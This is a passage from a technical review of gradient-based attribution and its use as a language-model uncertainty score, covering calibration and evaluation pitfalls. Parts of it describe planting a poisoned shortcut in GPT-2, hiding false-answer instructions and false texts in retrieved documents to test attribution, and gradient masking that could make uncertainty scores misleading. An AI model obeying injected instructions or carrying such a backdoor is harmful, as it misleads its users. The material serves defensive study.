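If low-scoring words are unimportant, deleting them should leave the words that matter. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) did this one word at a time in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They scored each word by multiplying its embedding by the gradient of the predicted answer's probability, removed a low-scoring word, and repeated this as long as the prediction stayed the same.

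One question, about a passage that contained the answer, was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The deletions reduced the question to "did", but the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The deletions left an average of 2.3 words in the reading-comprehension questions, 1.5 in the sentences from a sentence-pair task, and 2.3 in the questions about pictures.

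People could not make sense of what remained. Crowd workers' scores fell from 81 to 32 on reading comprehension and from 76 to 41 on the picture questions. When they had to choose between these fragments and randomly shortened versions of the same text, they split almost evenly.

The gradient correctly scored the deleted words as unimportant to the model. The fault lay in the model, which didn't need words that a reader would. Its prediction stayed the same after every deletion, and Feng and colleagues report that deleting each word and measuring the effect would have picked the same words. For a passage about two football teams, the first word deleted from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". Without it a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model stayed about 90 percent confident.

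Their explanation is that ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about meaningless input, so they trained the models further to spread their probability evenly on the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal questions barely changed, and the reading-comprehension questions could now be cut only to an average of 5.0 words.

The experiments also showed that importance scores can change quickly. In one question, removing a single word that had seemed unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. These scores came from deleting words rather than from gradients. Scores for individual words describe one exact text and don't show how the effect of one word depends on the others.

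### Do the impossibility theorems cover plain gradients?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods that are *complete* and *linear* can do no better than guessing on some basic questions about a model. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages over combinations of features, have both properties.

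The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 1$. Every complete method must then give the feature a score of 1. But near $x = 1$ the output could be rising, falling or flat, and the score is 1 in all three cases. With more features, we can similarly alter the function far from the input to produce any score we like, without changing anything near the input. For a sufficiently flexible set of models, this means that

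$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for any test based on the scores, where sensitivity is the share of real effects the test detects and specificity is the share of non-effects it correctly rules out, each in the worst case. A coin toss achieves equality.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. In the toy model, the four derivatives add up to 0.295, whereas the probability rises by 0.231 from the zero baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a feature from models that don't, if the change in the feature is small enough. This result nearly restates the definition of a derivative, and it doesn't apply to a change as large as deleting a word.

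Their experiments show that the exemption can make little difference. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range. Gradients often did much better than guessing on tables of data such as credit applications, where the networks may have learned simple functions. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. The researchers recommend running the model on many changed inputs instead. With ten features and a limit on how quickly the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of real effects without any false alarms.

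*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two words always occur together in the training data. One model may rely on the first word and an equally good model on the second, so no single ranking can be accurate for both. This limit applies to gradient rankings too, but it matters only if we want one explanation for all such models. It doesn't prevent a gradient from describing one particular model.

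### Finding planted words

The most convincing tests use models already known to rely on particular words. Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to three collections of texts, two of film reviews and one of comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In the others, a token determined the label only if another was also present, or the order of two tokens determined it. Classifiers trained on these texts were at least 99.7 percent accurate on new texts containing the tokens. Classifiers trained without the tokens scored 50 percent on the same texts, so the first group must have relied on the tokens.

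The table gives the share of planted tokens among the one or two highest-scoring tokens, as a range across the collections. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The L1 norm results are for the gradient of either the logit or the probability. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of masking random sets of words, here 3,000 sets per text.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
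| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

(Integrated gradients used the mask token as its baseline in BERT and the token for unknown words in the LSTM.)

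For BERT, the L1 norm was almost perfect and clearly the best of the four. The L2 norm gave the same results, to the precision reported. For the LSTM, the two norms were also nearly equal, but they did much worse and typically found only one of two planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers add their results to the vectors instead of replacing them. Current language models have the same design, so their gradients may also be less noisy.

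Switching from logits to probabilities did not change the results for the gradient norms, because in these two-class models it only multiplies the gradients of all the tokens in a text by the same factor.

The L1 norm did much better on BERT than in Yin and Neubig's grammar test, where nobody knew which words the model had used. But planted tokens are unusually easy to find because they completely determine the label. Also, no text contained two tokens that each determined the label on its own, which is the case where gradients should fail.

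Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a subtler shortcut in GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones, altering 0.3 percent of the training set. When positive reviews contained the second name, the model's accuracy on them fell from 84 to 54 percent. They traced much of this effect to a few attention heads in the later layers by swapping internal values between runs. Swapping values measures what a component contributes, so it avoids the main weakness of gradients, but it takes many more runs.

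### Tests on large language models

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the sensitivity score. They tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using the probability of the whole output as the target and adding up the token scores in each passage.

In one set of tests, an instruction to give a false answer was hidden at five random places in documents averaging more than 10,000 words, which were then cut into 100-word passages. In the other set, five false texts were added to a database from which the model received 50 texts per question. Each method was used to identify the five passages or texts most responsible for the false answer. The table shows the share each method got right and its running time in seconds, both as ranges over three datasets.

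| Method | Hidden instructions | Time | False texts | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity score | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 | 0.11–0.33 | 1–2 |
| Removing one text at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.21–0.25 | 2–3 | 0.61–0.74 | 1 |
| Supplying one text at a time | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.75–0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |

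The sensitivity score was barely better than chance at finding the instructions. The published results imply that about six of the roughly 110 to 180 passages in each document were planted, so guessing would be right 3% to 6% of the time. For the false texts, guessing would be right at most 10% of the time, and the sensitivity score did much better than that on only one of the three datasets.

Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long texts. Redundancy is another possible reason. One copy of the instruction was usually enough, so the model may not have been sensitive to any particular copy, just as the classifier wasn't sensitive to "superb" when "masterpiece" was also there. Wang and colleagues also use redundancy to explain why removing one text at a time worked poorly. Saturation of the output probability can't be the reason, because it shrinks all passages' scores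 by the same factor.

Giving the model each text alone and measuring the probability of the output was about as fast as taking the gradient and far more accurate. It has the opposite weakness, which is that it can miss texts that matter only in combination. If one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone is enough to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. In a test on GPT-4o mini where the hidden instructions worked only as a pair, this method found 14 percent of them. TracLLM, which tests texts in combination and repeatedly narrows its search to the most promising groups, found 95 percent.

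Gradients did much better in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examined 60 errors by language models on four realistic benchmarks. Altering the tokens that a standard gradient method ranked highest fixed 58 of the errors, compared with all 60 for each of two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. A difference of two errors could easily be due to chance, though the paper takes it as a sign that gradients are less faithful. The gradient scores were also spread over more tokens, which makes them harder to read but not necessarily wrong.

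Other recent comparisons mostly favour newer methods, in experiments by the people who developed them:

- Liu and colleagues differentiated either the length of the final vector or the whole output distribution with respect to the input embeddings. When they removed the tokens these scores picked out, the scores proved more faithful than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.
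- Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, added limited noise to each embedding and measured the effect on the output. They report better results than gradient methods on six language models and three tasks.
- Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, added second derivatives, which capture some of the curvature that a gradient misses, and also report consistent gains.
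- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced influence from the prompt through the model's written reasoning to its answer. On two 8-billion-parameter models, this beat attributing the answer directly to the prompt in all 40 tests, by 11 percent on average.

Most of these tests remove or mask tokens and measure the effect, which can mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a flaw in common metrics that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. Suppose two methods rank the tokens identically, but the first gives an average score of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The metric keeps four times as much of the text for the first method, so the output changes less and that method looks more faithful.

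Redundancy can also make such tests uninformative. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested gradient times input on the same Llama model by comparing the model's performance with the top tokens masked and with them kept. The gap was 29 points on reading comprehension (34 against 63) but only 1.7 on film reviews (82.7 against 84.3). A long review usually contains many signs of its sentiment, so masking some of them has little effect even if the model was using them. Tests with planted text avoid both problems because we know the right answer in advance.

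### Which objections matter for uncertainty?

Attribution is used to compare the words within a prompt, while an uncertainty score is used to compare whole prompts. Some objections to gradients therefore apply to only one of these uses.

The total sensitivity score may still measure uncertainty even if the scores for individual tokens favour the wrong words. Shuffling the scores among a prompt's tokens would make them useless for attribution but leave their sum unchanged. The poor results in the *TracLLM* tests therefore don't show that the total fails as a measure of uncertainty, although noise in the gradients could make both the attribution and the total less reliable. The randomisation tests are mainly evidence against other methods, and the theorem about complete and linear methods doesn't apply.

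Redundancy is a serious problem for attribution but can help when measuring uncertainty. The classifier's tiny gradients for "superb" and "masterpiece" don't show what caused its answer, but they correctly indicate that the answer is robust, since removing either word alone would not change it.

Changing logit gradients without changing predictions can make uncertainty scores that use a single logit as the target less reliable, because the added function can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect scores based on probabilities, but the facade does. In the sentiment model, the facade raised the first word's average share of the attribution from 6 to 68 percent. If it added only to that word's score, the total across all words must have roughly tripled, with almost no change in the predictions. A developer could also use gradient masking to make the uncertainty score misleadingly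 small. Deliberate manipulation is a concern for outside auditors, but much less so for people who compute the score on a model they trained themselves.

Input reduction is the most damaging for the use of gradients to measure uncertainty, even though the importance scores were accurate for the model. When the question about Tesla was reduced to "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, which lowers the factor $p(1-p)$ from 0.17 to 0.08. If the log-odds gradient of each word had stayed the same, every word's sensitivity score would have roughly halved, and there would also have been fewer scores to add up. The total would then be lower for the meaningless fragment than for the real question, so the model would look more certain with nearly all of the question removed.

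## How should the score be tested and calibrated before use?

Before acting on a sensitivity score, a user needs to know how often answers with similar scores are wrong, and whether they could have flagged the same answers using the output probability, which doesn't require a backward pass. Both checks require a set of answers that someone has marked as right or wrong.

### A number without units

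Doubling the toy model's embeddings and halving its weights halved the score without changing any output. In general, multiplying the embeddings by $c$ and dividing the weights applied to them by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$. Transformers can be rescaled in a similar way. As Liang and colleagues describe, current models normalise each vector before it enters an attention head or feed-forward network, and again before the output matrix. If we multiply the embeddings and everything the layers add to them by 10, the normalisation cancels the factor, so the probabilities stay the same but the sensitivity score falls to a tenth.

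Multiplying the score by the typical size of an embedding value removes this problem. In the toy model, the average absolute value is 0.35 and the score is 0.688, so the product is 0.241. After the change, the average is 0.70 and the score is 0.344, which gives the same product.

The number of dimensions also affects the score. Suppose two models have gradients with the same L2 norm, spread evenly over the vector. The L1 norm is 64 times the L2 norm if the vector has 4,096 numbers, and 128 times if it has 16,384. Dividing by the number of dimensions $d$, as SemGrad does, overcorrects and makes the larger model's score half the smaller one's. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ makes the scores equal, but only if the gradients are spread evenly. A score summed over tokens also tends to grow with the length of the prompt, so a cut-off chosen on short questions may flag most long ones.

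### From a score to a probability

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between normalising a score, which only puts it in the range from 0 to 1, and calibrating it, which makes it match the expected quality of the answer. A score that is only normalised still looks like a probability. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that returns "confidence scores" in this range for all its methods. One of these scores is the cosine similarity between several answers to the same question, and a similarity of 0.9 does not mean that 90 percent of answers with that score are right. Users can tune a weighted average of the methods' scores on labelled questions, for example to maximise AUROC. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so maximising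 it doesn't calibrate them.

Suppose the sensitivity scores in a large collection run from 0 to 20, and we convert each score $S$ into a confidence of $1 - S/20$. Ten new answers might look like this:

| | Five right answers | Five wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 4.0 |
| Confidence | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 |

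The wrong answer has the higher score in 24 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96. But the average confidence is 0.92, and only half the answers are right. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.39. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have produced a better Brier score of 0.25.

To calibrate the score, we can fit a logistic curve to the labelled answers:

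$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b(S - m)}}$$

Here $q$ is the confidence, $m$ is the score at which $q$ equals one half, and $b$ sets how steeply $q$ falls as the score rises. The best fit to these ten answers is about $b = 5.0$ and $m = 1.34$. A score of 1.0 now gives a confidence of 0.85, and a score of 1.8 gives 0.09. The average confidence is 0.50. The Brier score drops to 0.08, but this understates the error to expect on new answers because we measured it on the answers used for the fit. The AUROC is still 0.96 because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

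*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular curve and requires only that confidence never rises as the score rises. On the ten answers, it gives a confidence of 1 to the four lowest scores, 0.5 to the next two and 0 to the rest. Ten examples are too few to justify confidences of exactly 0 or 1, so this method needs far more data than a logistic fit. A third option, which Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues include in their benchmark, is to sort the labelled answers into bands by score and use the average quality in each band as the confidence for every answer in that band.

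### When the fitted curve stops working

A calibration curve fitted to one model can fail on another. If we switch to a model that gives identical probabilities but has embedding values twice as large, every score halves. The wrong answer that scored 1.8 now scores 0.9, and its calibrated confidence rises from 0.09 to 0.90.

A new prompt format can do the same. Suppose we add a fixed instruction whose tokens contribute 1.0 to every total and leave the other tokens' scores unchanged. A correct answer that scored 0.4 now scores 1.4, and its confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.43.

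We fitted the curve on data where half the answers were right, but that share may differ in a new domain. If 90 percent are right in the new domain, and right and wrong answers each have the same distribution of scores as before, we should multiply the odds that an answer is right by 9. A score of 1.4 then corresponds to a confidence of 0.87 instead of 0.43. We can make this correction if we know the new share of right answers, but the scores of right or wrong answers may also shift.

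Both logistic and isotonic fits assume that the error rate only rises or only falls as the score increases. But very small gradients may also indicate errors, as we saw with translations that ignore their source. Suppose 300 answers are split into three equal groups by score, with 40 errors in the lowest group, 10 in the middle and 40 in the highest. The AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a random score, even though the middle group has a quarter as many errors as either of the others. Plotting the error rate against the score would reveal this pattern.

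### Who marks the answers?

Most studies leave the marking to a program, and according to Liang and colleagues, papers often don't make clear what they count as correct. *ROUGE-L*, a common choice, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$. The two combine into

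$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.29. Many studies count anything below 0.3 as wrong, so they would mark this correct answer wrong.

Random marking errors do limited harm. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive their effect, which simplifies to

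$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(r + w - 1)$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC, $r$ is the share of answers marked right that are right, and $w$ is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If half the answers are right and the program mismarks 10 percent of them at random, an AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. If 90 percent are right, it appears as 0.65, because half of the answers marked wrong are then actually right. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of methods survives.

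Errors in the correctness labels can change how uncertainty scores rank against each other if both the errors and the scores depend on something like answer length. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so any score that rises with answer length looks better than it is. This probably applies to a sensitivity score that uses the log-probability of the answer as its target, since it tends to grow with length. A score that uses the probability itself tends to shrink as answers get longer, so it would probably look worse than it is.

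Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, marking the answers in seven ways. Answer length alone was competitive with the other methods when marking was based on shared words, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with people, who marked 450 answers. But all 450 came from a Qwen model, and one of the judges was a larger Qwen model, so the agreement may be lower for answers from other models.

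*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports how much the marking method can change an AUROC. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. EigenScore and eRank measure how widely the model's internal vectors spread.

| Method | ROUGE-L marking | Judge marking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
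| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first. The paper reports a 45.9 percent drop for perplexity, but that figure is relative to the lower value. The drop is 31 percent of the original 0.852.

Judges also make errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC can reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging the AUROC over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges reduced it little further.

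Researchers can make an uncertainty measure look better by choosing the way of marking answers that most favours it. When the marks were averaged over several judges, the probability of the least likely token was among the three best uncertainty measures in 12.5 percent of tests. Choosing the marking method to suit it raised this to 50 percent. Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the result exactly, for example by running tests on generated code.

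### Is it only measuring length?

*The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length can predict errors even when a judge grades the answers. For the Mistral model, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.713, averaged over three datasets. Semantic entropy reached 0.732 and perplexity 0.635. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' results, but they asked for a single brief sentence, which may have left less variation in length. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as errors, and refusals are often longer than short factual answers.

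Length should therefore be one of the baselines. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of length from the score. It fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length of the output, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. If the line is $0.5 + 0.02L$ for an output of $L$ tokens, a 50-token answer with a score of 1.7 is 0.2 above the line, and a 5-token answer with a score of 0.9 is 0.3 above it. The shorter answer therefore counts as more uncertain after the correction, although its raw score is lower.

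Dividing an uncertainty score by output length does not always remove its dependence on length. In German-to-English translation with Llama 3.1, perplexity and average entropy per token both fell as outputs got longer, even though both are averaged over tokens. Removing this trend improved results in most translation tests, in the best case from 0.45 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

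On arithmetic problems, longer solutions were wrong more often, so removing the whole length trend would discard useful information. For these problems, Vashurin and colleagues add back the part of the trend that reflects quality, which requires labelled answers.

The correction has to be fitted separately for each model. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation between perplexity and length was 0.84 for a Llama model and −0.42 for the Mistral model. A linear correction may also not fit the sensitivity score. In the earlier example, where the target was the probability of the whole answer, the score rose with length up to about 9 tokens and then fell. Comparing answers of similar length is safer. If the score is summed over the prompt, the prompts should also be similar in length.

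### Questions with more than one right answer

Most benchmarks use questions with a single right answer, which can make uncertainty methods look more reliable than they are. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built two datasets, with 468 and 2,553 questions, in which a question can have several right answers. For each question, they estimated a "true" distribution of answers $p^*$ from how often Wikipedia supports each one. For a question about the fire triangle, the estimates were 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen.

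They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between $p^*$ and the model's distribution $p$, and test whether a method ranks questions by it. The result can be interpreted like an AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5. The table averages the published results over six models, except for the last row, which covers ensembles of three models.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
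| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Linear regression on hidden states | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods fell below 0.5, so they ranked questions in the wrong direction. To see why, suppose four answers are equally good. A model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 1.39 and a KL divergence of 0. A model that gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17 but a divergence of 2.1. Entropy ranks the second model as more certain, although its distribution is much further from the true one.

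Whether this is a failure depends on what a user wants. The second model nearly always gives an acceptable answer. If the question asks for one desert animal, a model that always says "camel" is always right, however often Wikipedia mentions other animals. The results show that these methods don't measure the distance from $p^*$, but not that they fail to detect wrong answers.

Tomov and colleagues also prove that no function of $p$ alone can measure this distance, because the same $p$ may match the truth exactly or be far from it. This result applies to the factor $p(1-p)$ in the sensitivity score, but not to the log-odds gradient, which also depends on how the probabilities change with the input. Tomov and colleagues didn't test any gradient method, so whether the log-odds gradient does better is an open question.

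Goloburda and colleagues did mark answers as right or wrong, and the methods they tested also did worse when questions had several answers. The best method depended on the type of question. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with the similarity of sampled answers, scored highest on single-answer questions, at 0.64, but fell to 0.39 on questions with several answers, where semantic entropy scored highest, at 0.43. The score for asking the model to state its confidence fell most, from 0.61 to 0.26. Answer lengths were similar across the question types, so length doesn't explain these drops.

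Their results also show why a single calibration curve can mislead. Right answers had higher uncertainty scores on questions with several answers than on questions with one, so a curve fitted on single-answer questions would make the model look less reliable than it is on questions with several. Answers to unclear questions had lower scores than wrong answers, so the same curve would give them too much confidence. Fitting a separate curve for each type of question would help only if we could tell which type a new question is.

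### A test for the sensitivity score

A fair test could proceed as follows:

1. *Split the questions into two parts.* Use the first to choose the target, the norm, the sum or mean, and whether high scores count as a warning. Use the second only for the final result. Otherwise a researcher could turn an AUROC of 0.42 into 0.58 by reversing the score afterwards.
2. *Record the baselines.* For each answer, save the log-probability, the entropy, and the lengths of the prompt and the answer.
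3. *Mark the answers in several ways.* Use judges from different model families, preferably not the one under test, and have people check a sample. Include at least one task with exact marking.
4. *Look for added information.* Run the two checks described earlier (regressions with and without the gradient, and comparisons at nearly equal probability), but control for length as well. Fit the regressions on the first part and compare them on the second.
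5. *Separate the question types.* Report results for questions with one right answer, several right answers and missing details, and plot the share of errors against the score for each.
6. *Change the conditions.* Apply the calibration curve to another prompt format and another subject without refitting it, and compare the stated confidence with the share of right answers.

The test needs many questions. With 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015. Two methods scored on the same answers share some of this error, so it is better to compare them by resampling the questions many times and measuring how much the difference between their AUROCs varies. If only a tenth of the questions have several right answers, the standard error for that group is about 0.05, which is too large to detect most of the reported differences between methods.
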